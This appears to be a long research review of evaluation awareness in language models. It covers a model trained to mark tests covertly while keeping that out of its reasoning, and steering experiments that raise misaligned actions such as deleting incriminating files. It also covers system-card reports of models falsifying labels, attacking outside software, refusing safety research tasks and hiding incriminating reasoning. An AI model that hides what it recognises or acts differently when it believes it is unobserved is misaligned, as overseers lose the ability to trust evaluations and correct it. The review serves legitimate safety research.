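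If the words do stand for recognition of a test, the experiment links that recognition to report and to one other kind of behaviour. This meets the availability definition only if one use besides report is enough. The evidence for "France" is much broader, because the researchers moved the same representation into many questions and checked each answer. For "I am being tested", they would need to take the state from a run in which the model had recognised a test and transfer it into several unrelated tasks. They would also need to find a state that distinguishes "I am being tested" from "this story is fictional", because the words on the list do not.

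## Models trained to reveal when they recognise a test

To check a detector of evaluation awareness, researchers need to know whether the model took each prompt for a test. Donnelly and colleagues argue that none of the usual labels provides this information. For the student's biology question, asking the model would itself raise the possibility of a test, and the source label is "real use" whatever the model thought. The model's reasoning may not mention a test either, because, as Anthropic warns, a model may act on its beliefs about its situation without writing them down.

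These labels can also move in opposite directions. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of evaluations, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it brought up the subject unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have recognised fewer tests while it was working, or it may have recognised more and written about them less.

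Source labels can even favour the worse of two detectors. Suppose a model takes a share *r* of tests and a share *u* of real messages for tests. A detector that always identified the model's verdict correctly would, if scored against the source of each prompt, have

AUROC = (1 + *r* − *u*) / 2.

With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1, this perfect detector scores only 0.70. A detector of multiple-choice formatting could easily score higher.

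### How the marker model learned its rule

Donnelly and colleagues built a *model organism*, a model trained to have a known property so that researchers can check detection methods against it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation or the marker in its reasoning. The marker should appear even if the model first suspects a test halfway through its reasoning.

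The training had three stages:

1. *Synthetic documents.* GPT-4.1 wrote 164,470 documents, about 90 million tokens, about a fictional company called Guild AI. According to these documents, its X100 models add the marker when they classify an interaction as an evaluation. Qwen learned to predict this text, much as the models in the Pangolin experiments learned from descriptions of chatbots.
2. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The model now used the marker, but it also reasoned at length about whether to use it. On eight datasets, 56 percent of its reasoning traces contained the marker itself. Donnelly and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro delete such passages from the traces, then trained the model on 5,000 of the edited responses.
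3. *Preference training.* They used DPO on 31,644 pairs of responses. In half of the pairs, the model learned to prefer the edited response to the original. In the other half, the rejected response also had the wrong marker behaviour, with the marker missing from an evaluation or added to a real message.

For the second and third stages, they kept benchmark responses only if the marker was present and WildChat responses only if it was absent. This preserved verdicts the model had already reached, but it also made the marker match the source of the prompt perfectly in the training data. The model could therefore have learned to add the marker when responding to anything that looks like a benchmark, whether or not it represents itself as being tested.

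The training succeeded in separating the marker from explicit remarks. Donnelly and colleagues had a language model judge 3,457 reasoning traces, 714 of which led to an answer with the marker. At least 617 of those 714 mentioned neither a test question nor an intent to evaluate. However, 26 of the 119 traces that did mention a test question led to an answer without the marker.

### When the marker appeared

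Donnelly and colleagues ran the model on 16 datasets with several system prompts. The basic prompt said the model belonged to the X100 series. Three others each added a further statement, either that the model was undergoing a capability evaluation, that an enterprise customer was using it, or that it was not being evaluated. The table shows how often the marker appeared on some of the datasets, next to how often the original Qwen model mentioned a test question or an intent to evaluate. The original model almost never produced the marker.

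| Dataset | Original model mentions a test question | Original model mentions intent to evaluate | Marker, basic prompt | Marker, told "evaluation" | Marker, told "deployed" | Marker, told "not evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 43.0% | 2.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 44.5% | 1.5% | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
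| HarmBench | 0.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with invented names) | 8.0% | 27.0% | 4.8% | 87.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 10.0% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 70.8% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment (office simulations) | 4.5% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

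With the basic prompt, the marker was more common on real messages from WildChat than on HarmBench. By the formula above, a detector that predicted the marker perfectly would separate HarmBench from WildChat with an AUROC of only 0.45.

To validate the marker, Donnelly and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare it with the original model's remarks on the same 3,176 prompts. For two yes-or-no labels, tau equals the ordinary correlation. Tau was 0.42 for remarks about test questions and −0.09 for remarks about an intent to evaluate. The marker appeared on 72.4 percent of the prompts that the original model had called test questions and on 16.5 percent of the rest. They conclude that the marker responds to test-like cues that the original model also recognises, but not to cues about why someone is asking.

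Most of this agreement is between datasets, however. MMLU scores high on both measures and HarmBench scores low on both. Even if the two measures were unrelated within each dataset, the average rates for all 16 datasets would produce an expected correlation of about 0.35 for test questions and −0.09 for intent. So the marker and the remarks about test questions agree only slightly more than the averages alone would produce, and the averages account for the negative result for intent. The marker may still be accurate for individual prompts, but a tau of 0.42 is weak evidence that it is.

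The marker also fails on unfamiliar kinds of task. It hardly ever appeared in the office simulations, even when the system prompt said the model was being evaluated, so its absence there does not show that the model failed to recognise a test.

### A label for belief

When the model was told "You are not currently being evaluated", the marker appeared on fewer than 1 percent of prompts in every dataset, and on MMLU it fell from 99.7 to 0.1 percent. Yet that statement puts "I am being tested" in the model's awareness set, as any mention of a test does, so the marker should have appeared on nearly every prompt if it tracked awareness in this sense.

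The marker therefore tracks something closer to belief, as its designers intended. In epistemic logic terms, it should appear when the model explicitly believes that it is being tested. If it doesn't appear, the model may not have considered whether it is being tested, may have concluded that it isn't, or may be unsure. Even a detector that predicted the marker perfectly could not distinguish unawareness from disbelief.

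The belief may also be about something other than the model's own situation. When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that a customer was using it, the marker still appeared on 98.3 percent of MMLU questions. They suggest that the model can believe, without contradiction, both that it is deployed and that it is being evaluated. The marker may instead mostly mean "this is a test question", which is true of an MMLU item even when a customer sends it. The student's question would then probably receive the marker too. But the marker doesn't depend only on the question's format, because telling the model it was being evaluated raised the rate on HarmBench from 5.0 to 94.3 percent.

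The system-prompt results also have a simpler explanation. The synthetic documents state that X100 models use the marker in evaluations and omit it elsewhere, so the model may treat the added sentence as an instruction to use or omit the marker. The training data also included responses to the "evaluation" prompt, which makes the increase under that prompt less surprising. Changing how realistic a prompt looks, without mentioning evaluation, would be a better test of whether the marker follows the model's beliefs.

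### Trying to predict the marker

Donnelly and colleagues next tested whether linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles could predict the marker from activations. They built all the detectors from the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the marker meant. They read activations at 11 positions, from the start of the user's message to shortly after the start of the answer, and used only those before the marker appeared.

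They compared prompts with and without the marker within the same dataset. This makes the task harder than separating benchmark items from user messages, and it leaves less room for a detector to succeed by recognising the format. All three methods did best at the last token before the model began to reason:

| Dataset | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian lens readout | Best activation oracle readout |
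|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median AUC | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

On Triggers, no method did clearly better than guessing. The BBH scores may reflect an accident of wording, because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

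Even these figures are for the best of many attempts. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the words from the lens and 18 ways of questioning the oracle. They also scored 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, choosing the layer as they did for the real probes. The 95th percentile of these neutral directions had a median AUC of 0.692, which is higher than the best probe's 0.661. When they questioned the oracle again with its special training switched off, the best score was 0.580, so the training had added little. The best lens readout compared words such as "test" and "benchmark" with words such as "customer" and "real". A readout based on Anthropic's published word list had a median AUC of only 0.531.

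One of the ten probes was a direction built from 16 pairs of sentences, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Its median AUC for the marker was 0.485, no better than guessing.

Yet steering with the same direction changed how often the marker appeared. Adding it in six layers raised the rate on WildChat from 14.8 to 37.5 percent, and steering the other way lowered the rate on BBH from 63.2 to 37.9 percent. So a direction can influence a behaviour when researchers add it, even if its natural strength doesn't predict that behaviour. The earlier cases showed the reverse, where a signal was easy to decode but had no effect.

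#### Why the detectors may have failed

Donnelly and colleagues call this an easy setting, because the model relies on obvious cues and reveals in its answer that it recognises the test. If so, a detector that fails here is unlikely to succeed with a model that completely hides that it recognises a test. But the task was also difficult for reasons that have little to do with awareness.

The labels may be noisy. Each label comes from a single response, which Donnelly and colleagues justify by showing that the overall marker rate hardly changed when they ran the same prompts eight times. However, a stable overall rate does not show that the marker appeared on the same prompts each time. If each of *n* prompts had the same independent chance *p* of producing a marker, the rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of

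√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For the 200 EvalAwareBench prompts in this check, *p* was 0.119, so the expected deviation is 2.3 percentage points, and the observed deviation was 1.9. Eight runs give only a rough estimate, but the marker may have appeared largely by chance on these prompts. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the marker, no detector could beat 0.5 before the model began to reason. For BBH, the expected deviation is 3.4 points and the observed deviation was 1.1, so the prompt must have largely determined whether the marker appeared.

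Fine-tuning could also have changed how the model represents tests, and detectors built from the original model would then miss the new representation. Researchers could check this by training a probe to predict the marker on some prompts and testing it on others. The probe might detect a plan to write the marker rather than recognition of a test, but if it failed, that would suggest the information was absent or hard to decode linearly.

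The marker may be a form of report. When Donnelly and colleagues asked the model whether it would use the symbol in normal deployment, it explained that it adds the symbol only when it recognises a formal assessment. In another conversation it denied using special tokens, after reasoning that some details might be confidential. A model that can explain its marker and choose whether to disclose it is communicating in a code, so its recognition is unverbalised only in that it uses a symbol instead of words. An ordinary model has no such code, and a test-related signal that affects its answers but that it cannot report could look quite different inside the network. The results also come from a single model and training recipe, and the training slightly lowered the model's accuracy (from 91.5 to 88.4 percent on MMLU) and made its responses much shorter.

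### Type hints as a marker

Other researchers studied models trained to write more Python type hints when they believe they are being evaluated. The type hints serve as a similar label for that belief, but only in coding tasks. Kroiz, Kocher and Hua found evidence that one such model recognised tests without saying so, and they could still steer the model.

UK AISI examined a simple version based on Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B. When the model could reason first, it used type hints in about 70 percent of answers if the prompt said it was being evaluated and 12 percent if the prompt said it was deployed. Nearly all of the extra use of type hints came with explicit remarks about evaluation. When the model had to answer immediately, it made almost no such remarks but still used type hints in about 25 percent of evaluation answers and 11 percent of deployment answers.

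UK AISI also tried to remove the remarks by *resampling*, or generating the response again until no remark appeared. Type hints remained in about half of these answers. UK AISI suggests that a test can influence the reasoning without being mentioned in it, for instance when the reasoning appeals to "professional coding standards". A trace that doesn't mention a test, like the edited traces used to train the marker model, may therefore still depend on the model having recognised one. These results were sensitive to the exact wording of the prompts, and most alternative wordings produced much less awareness by either measure.

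Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), also used resampling, and removed every remark their monitor could detect. Their Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation-like contexts, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often. Probes they had trained on contrasts unrelated to coding remained predictive in the answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71. Montoya and colleagues conclude that analysing activations can detect awareness that monitoring a model's words would miss.

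This looks more encouraging than the results for the marker, but the two tasks differ. Montoya and colleagues compare evaluation-like contexts with deployment-like ones, so a probe can benefit from any difference between the contexts. Donnelly and colleagues tried to distinguish prompts within one dataset by the model's own response to them, which probes may fail to do even if they can tell the two kinds of context apart.

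### Concept poisoning

*Concept poisoning* trains a model to link an arbitrary word to a concept without ever stating the link, whereas the marker model learned an explicit rule about its own behaviour. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to begin its replies with "esk" when a text discussed evaluation in general terms and with "elm" when it discussed deployment. The training included no prompts from real evaluations or deployments, so it could not teach the model which datasets to treat as tests. The marker model's training may have taught it this.

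The researchers then gave the model ordinary benchmark items and user messages and measured how likely the reply was to begin with each word. They classified a prompt as deployment if the probability of "elm" exceeded that of "esk" by more than a chosen threshold. About 65 percent of these classifications matched the researchers' labels for the datasets. The classifications of a set of role-plays did not match the labels, and the researchers could not tell whether the method had failed or the model had taken the role-plays for deployment. Because they had no labels for individual prompts, they faced the same problem that the marker model was meant to solve.

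An experiment on rudeness avoided this problem, because anyone can see whether a reply is rude. The researchers trained a model to reply rudely whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt, then linked another token to rude text. The probability of that token at the start of a reply predicted rudeness with an AUC of 0.787. When they linked the token to excessive enthusiasm instead, the tag did not make the token more likely.

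The difference between the two probabilities measures belief. If a prompt made the model consider both possibilities equally, "esk" and "elm" could both become more likely and the difference would stay the same. The sum of the two probabilities would be a better candidate measure of awareness, because it could rise whenever the question came up, whichever answer the model favoured. Researchers would still have to check that the sum did not rise for unrelated reasons, such as any mention of software.

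The training also affects the evaluation awareness it is meant to measure. When the researchers used linked tokens to steer models towards "evaluation" or "deployment", the fine-tuned model showed much more evaluation awareness than the original with either token. They attribute this to frequent discussion of testing in the training data. The marker model was trained on about 90 million tokens on a similar subject, so it may also show more evaluation awareness than the Qwen model it came from.

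## Audits of released models

Released models have no built-in marker that shows when they recognise a test, so developers and outside testers count how often the models mention being tested, question them about transcripts, decode their activations and steer them. Most results appear in *system cards*, the technical reports that companies publish with new models.

### What models write unprompted

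Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew attention in 2025 because its replies to testers often included the claim that it was being tested. According to Fortune (2025), one reply to safety researchers read, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

How often it made such remarks depended heavily on the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a rate of over 80 percent on 100 *honeypots*, scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave for its own benefit, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The rate was 100 percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but 10 percent on a test about financial crimes. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a rate of 10 to 15 percent in Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 percent in earlier models.

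Developers can end up discarding their own results when a model says it is being tested. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The company explains in the model's system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model often said it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests when it said nothing, because the set contains only variants of three scenarios.

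Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that two outside testers got very different results on how often the model mentioned being evaluated. UK AISI found such remarks in 2.3 percent of interactions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, observed "high levels" of them and declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed many further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. The testers used different tasks, so both findings can be right.

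Whether stated awareness rises or falls between models can depend on the audit. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* notes that Anthropic found more stated awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Tests with Petri, Anthropic's public auditing tool, found less, but Anthropic seems confident that the Petri result is wrong.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo again reports that the model often said it was being evaluated. Astra did so in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised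 the tests and the testing period was short.

A low rate of remarks may also reflect the prompt more than the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed. Removing instructions to reflect from the system prompt eliminated stated awareness where it did appear, even in capable models. Instructing a model to think about its situation may add "I am being tested" to the awareness set, just as a direct question does.

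### Real traffic as a baseline

Developers can compare tests with real use because they have records of both. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write that turn again, while another language model simulated tool responses. Reasoning that showed evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs and 2.8 percent of Sol's. In the original traffic, where the tasks were real, the rate was 0.76 percent.

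The original traffic came from several models, so 0.76 percent is not Astra's own rate in real use. OpenAI therefore prefers another measure of realism. It showed Sol the original run and a simulated Astra run of the same task and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated run 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This test measures what Sol can detect by comparing two finished runs, and Astra may detect more while carrying out a run.

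OpenAI also checked whether these remarks could explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of awareness in its reasoning, Astra received about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore doesn't account for Astra's advantage, though with so few flags, the small difference between the two percentages could easily be chance.

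Unverbalized awareness could still account for some of it. In separate evaluations, OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to write down incriminating information. So excluding runs based on what their reasoning contains is a less reliable check for Astra than for earlier models.

### What models answer when asked

Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83 on the 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, below a human baseline of 0.92. Models have since scored in a similar range on a newer benchmark by Li and colleagues. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes how UK AISI examines whether models can tell its own safety tests from real use. In these tests, the model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company.

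Anthropic gave the institute an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days of testing. The institute's summary, which Anthropic prints in the system card, compares it with two earlier models:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies which of two conversations was an evaluation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
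| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

The score that rose from 12.5 to 45.5 percent depends both on how well a model can tell the two kinds of conversation apart and on how readily it answers "evaluation". A model that called every conversation an evaluation would score 100 percent. Sonnet 4.5 recognised slightly more evaluations than Opus 4.5 when shown one conversation at a time, although it was clearly worse at choosing between two.

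Having the model choose between two conversations avoids this problem. If it scores each conversation and picks the one with the higher score, its success rate equals its AUROC. This rate rose from 0.72 for Opus 4.5 to 0.80 for Opus 4.6.

A standard model from signal detection theory shows how much of the larger jump this improvement could explain. Suppose that the scores for tests and for real conversations follow two normal curves of equal width, and that the model answers "evaluation" when a score exceeds a threshold. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

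*d* = √2 · Φ⁻¹(share of pairs judged correctly),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.82 for Opus 4.5 and 1.19 for Opus 4.6. To recognise 12.5 percent of evaluations, Opus 4.5 must have set a threshold at which it would also misclassify about 2 percent of real conversations. With the same rate of false alarms, Opus 4.6 would have recognised about 22 percent of evaluations. To reach 45.5 percent, it would have to misclassify about 10 percent of real conversations.

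If the assumptions are roughly right, most of the jump came from a greater tendency to answer "evaluation". UK AISI could check this from the rate at which each model labelled real conversations as tests. The summary in the card does not include that rate.

#### Did awareness grow?

Evaluation awareness fell by about four-fifths from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 when measured by unprompted remarks, but rose when measured by answers to questions. A strict reading of the question-answering definition puts "I am being tested" in the awareness set of all three models, because each did better than chance with pairs. The definition implies that awareness grew only if we count a higher success rate as more awareness.

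The availability definition doesn't give an answer, because a model that reads a finished transcript may work out its answer from the text instead of reporting a state it had during the task. Applying the decodability definition requires comparable readings from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic estimated unverbalized awareness in Opus 4.6 by having an activation oracle describe 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test. It found very high rates, but this test did not include Opus 4.5.

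Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is good at distinguishing evaluations from real use but "not consistently forthright about this awareness". This assumes that the model recognised the tests while it was working. UK AISI's figures would equally fit a model that became better at sorting transcripts but less often considered on its own whether it was being tested.

The change in refusals somewhat supports the second interpretation. Opus 4.6 refused far fewer research tasks, and its refusals suggested less suspicion of the user's intentions. A model that refuses a request out of distrust can mention in its refusal that the request may be a test. If remarks about being tested became less frequent mainly because refusals did, the drop reflects a change in how the model treats users. UK AISI could check this by comparing the rates only among interactions in which both models helped.

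### Suppressing the signal

Anthropic first steered a model against evaluation awareness during a pre-release audit in the case of Sonnet 4.5. It selected 14 vectors that might represent or support this awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, including features for "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content". Four were differences between the activations for two prompts, such as:

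- "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user."
- "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user."

Only the first of these sentences mentions testing, which makes the pair different from the user-and-evaluator pairs of earlier sections. In the toy network with one coordinate for whether the question has arisen and another for the verdict, the difference between the sentences is

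(1, −1) − (0, 0) = (1, −1).

Subtracting this vector from a model that has recognised a test would return it to (0, 0), the state in which it never considered whether it was being tested. Steering with this vector could therefore make the model unaware of the test, whereas steering with the other pairs would at best make it conclude that it is not being tested. But a real model may also take the second sentence as a statement that the conversation is genuine.

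When Anthropic subtracted the vectors, the results depended on the test:

| Test | States awareness, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors significantly reduced Sonnet 4.5's remarks about tests, but most either did not raise misaligned actions or raised them to at most 5 percent. Without steering, the previous model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the honeypots and over 40 percent of the sabotage prompts. Sonnet 4.5 thus looked better than Sonnet 4 even when Anthropic suppressed the signal. An earlier version from the same training run was more sensitive to steering, which sometimes pushed its rate of misaligned actions on the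 honeypots above Sonnet 4's.

As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random autoencoder features. These caused a smaller drop in remarks about tests and no misaligned actions. If Anthropic ran each feature on all 100 prompts, there were no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs, so an arbitrary disturbance of this size would be very unlikely to produce the effect. The control is less informative for the four prompt-based vectors, because Anthropic matched the lengths of the random features only to the other autoencoder features.

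In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research considers the honeypot results what one would expect if these features causally influenced behaviour. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion but lists other possible explanations. A vector might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, although none of the prompts mentions good or bad conduct, or steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. In one run, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, whereas it usually discusses this when it misbehaves without steering. The unsteered model had refused the same prompt without mentioning a test, so Anthropic sees some evidence that unverbalized awareness contributed to the refusal.

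To find out whether the features matter without steering, Anthropic collected ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the strength of four of these features predicted misaligned behaviour slightly better than chance. They explained only a small part of the variation between responses, which suggests that other factors usually matter more, even though steering shows that these features can influence behaviour.

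#### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it used four prompt-based vectors and set the steering strength at a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, which was about the highest strength that didn't make the model produce odd text. It also used better controls, which came from pairs of similar sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

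Only the vector for testing versus conversation had a clear effect. In automated audits, it reduced remarks about tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and to obey harmful system prompts. The steered model behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, even where remarks about tests became much rarer. Suppressing awareness didn't raise the model's scores on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign that it had been underperforming on purpose.

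The blackmail result is hard to interpret because the suppression was incomplete. Steering nearly eliminated remarks about tests, but the activation oracle still found fairly high rates of unverbalized awareness, so the model may have declined to blackmail anyone because it still recognised the test. However, occasional errors could have kept the measured rate high, since a response counted as aware if even one of the 50 descriptions was positive. The autoencoder audit of the same model used the same rule.

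Later cards report similar effects. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the system card for Mythos Preview, steering again increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did, and that tests seem largely distinguishable from real use in its activations. It describes the effects on behaviour as modest.

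Anthropic also points out that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested may not show how it would behave in real use. Opus 4.6 may consider whether it is being tested as part of recognising an attempt at misuse. If it also does this with real users, it would be cautious with them too, and steering would have removed a safeguard that normally protects them.

### How recognition changes a safety score

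*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* is a 2026 study of open-weight models by the interpretability company Goodfire and UK AISI. According to Bharadwaj's summary, its main findings are that newer models state awareness of being evaluated more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are. One comparison is between OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which share a base model and training data and differ only in how long they were trained, so architecture and data can't explain a change between them.

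Simple arithmetic shows how the inflation would work. Suppose a model behaves safely with probability *a* when it says it is being tested and with probability *b* when it doesn't. If it makes such remarks in a share *v* of test runs and never in real use, then the test overstates its safety by

*v*(*a* − *b*).

With *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.80 and *v* = 0.1, the test score is 0.815. If a later version makes the remark in 40 percent of runs and is otherwise unchanged, its score rises to 0.86, although it is no safer in real use.

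This calculation assumes that recognising the test causes the safer behaviour. A crude request for help with a crime may be easy both to refuse and to recognise as a test, in which case *a* would exceed *b* even if recognition had no effect. Feng and colleagues found that such remarks had very little effect on QwQ-32B's refusals, which is a reason to be cautious about the assumption.

Recognition may also make a model look worse. For the GPT-6 Astra card, UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

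Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger, but UK AISI doesn't yet know whether this was the case. A false belief that an environment is simulated can also be dangerous. UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

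### What a developer can establish

Unlike outside testers, developers can steer a closed model, compare versions from different stages of training, and replay real traffic. With suitable controls, they can show that suppressing a particular signal changes behaviour on a particular test. The size of the change can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use, because developers choose the steering vectors and tune their strength, and the honeypots offer far stronger inducements to misbehave than most ordinary tasks. Finding no change is even weaker evidence when the signal remains after the attempted suppression, as it did in the blackmail test.

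Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out. A model that misbehaved in 3 percent of honeypots would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 100 in a test of that size. Anthropic's main audit of Opus 4.6 was much larger, with around 100,000 queries, but these came from only about 750 starting instructions. Anthropic says that such an audit is certain to miss some very rare failures. UK AISI warns that its own method might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when confident of success. It reports that its follow-up tests of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview again found no spontaneous sabotage, but these tests have the same limitation.

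The choice of judges is another weakness. A version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual safeguards conducted and scored Anthropic's main audit of Opus 4.6. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions, and argues that the Opus 4.8 card underestimates evaluation awareness. A grader could miss the same cues as the model it grades in every transcript.

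Outside testers can reduce this problem only if developers give them enough time and access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo compared Astra's stated awareness with that of GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced.

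## How the signal varies in strength and with context

A probe gives a number that changes with the layer, the token position and the wording of the prompt. To count how often a model is aware of a test, an auditor has to turn these numbers into a yes or no for each response. Epistemic logic also uses a yes or no, since a proposition either belongs to an awareness set or doesn't. Getting an awareness set from probe scores therefore requires deciding what the scores measure, how high a score must be to count and where in the network to take it. The formulas and invented scores below are original unless a source is cited.

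### What a score could express

Suppose a probe gives the student's biology question a score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. This number could express any of three quantities:

- *Strength of encoding*: how far the activation lies along the direction for "I am being tested", relative to how much activations usually vary along it.
- *The model's confidence*: how likely the model takes it to be that it is being tested.
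- *The probe's certainty*: how likely the label "test" is, given this activation and the probe's training data.

A model could encode very clearly that a test is only 20 percent likely, which would combine a strong encoding with low confidence. The probe's certainty can change even if the model doesn't. Let *c* be the activation's position along the probe's direction. Suppose that in the training data *c* follows a normal curve around +1 for tests and around −1 for real messages, both with standard deviation σ, and that the two kinds are equally common. The probability that a prompt is a test is then

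1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−2*c*/σ²</sup>).

For an activation at *c* = 0.5, this gives a score of 0.73 if σ is 1 and 0.98 if σ is 0.5. A probe trained on more uniform prompts would therefore give the same activation a much higher score.

Scores based on a model's answers are ambiguous too. Li and colleagues used a set of 20 questions about whether a transcript comes from a test, and scored each transcript by the share of questions that the model answered with "evaluation". If a model always considered a test 60 percent likely and always gave the more likely answer, the transcript would score 1. The share therefore measures how stable the answer is across wordings, which may differ from the model's confidence.

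The two language-model judges that Heidari and colleagues compared also seem to have graded different things. Olmo3-32B wrote in one trace, "The user might be testing consistency here." The judge using a 0–3 scale gave this a 1, for weak or ambiguous evidence, and the judge using a 0–100 scale gave it 100. The low grade fits the model's hesitant wording, and the high grade fits its plain mention of a test. The longer scale did not produce finer grades, because its scores clustered at 0 and around 98. The judges' agreement on whether a response showed any awareness was at most 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

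### How the threshold changes the set

Even a score with a clear meaning needs a threshold before it yields a set. Suppose a detector measures how strongly a model takes each proposition into account, whatever it concludes, and gives these invented scores at two points in the student's conversation:

| Proposition | End of the student's question | Midway through the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
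| Mitochondria make most of a cell's ATP | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| This is a test question | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| I am being tested | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The student has an exam soon | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At the end of the question, only the proposition about mitochondria meets a threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds "this is a test question", and lowering it to 0.3 adds "I am being tested". The threshold also affects when the model counts as aware of being tested. With 0.5, it became aware while it was reasoning. With 0.3, it was aware both at the end of the question and later, and with 0.8 it was aware at neither point.

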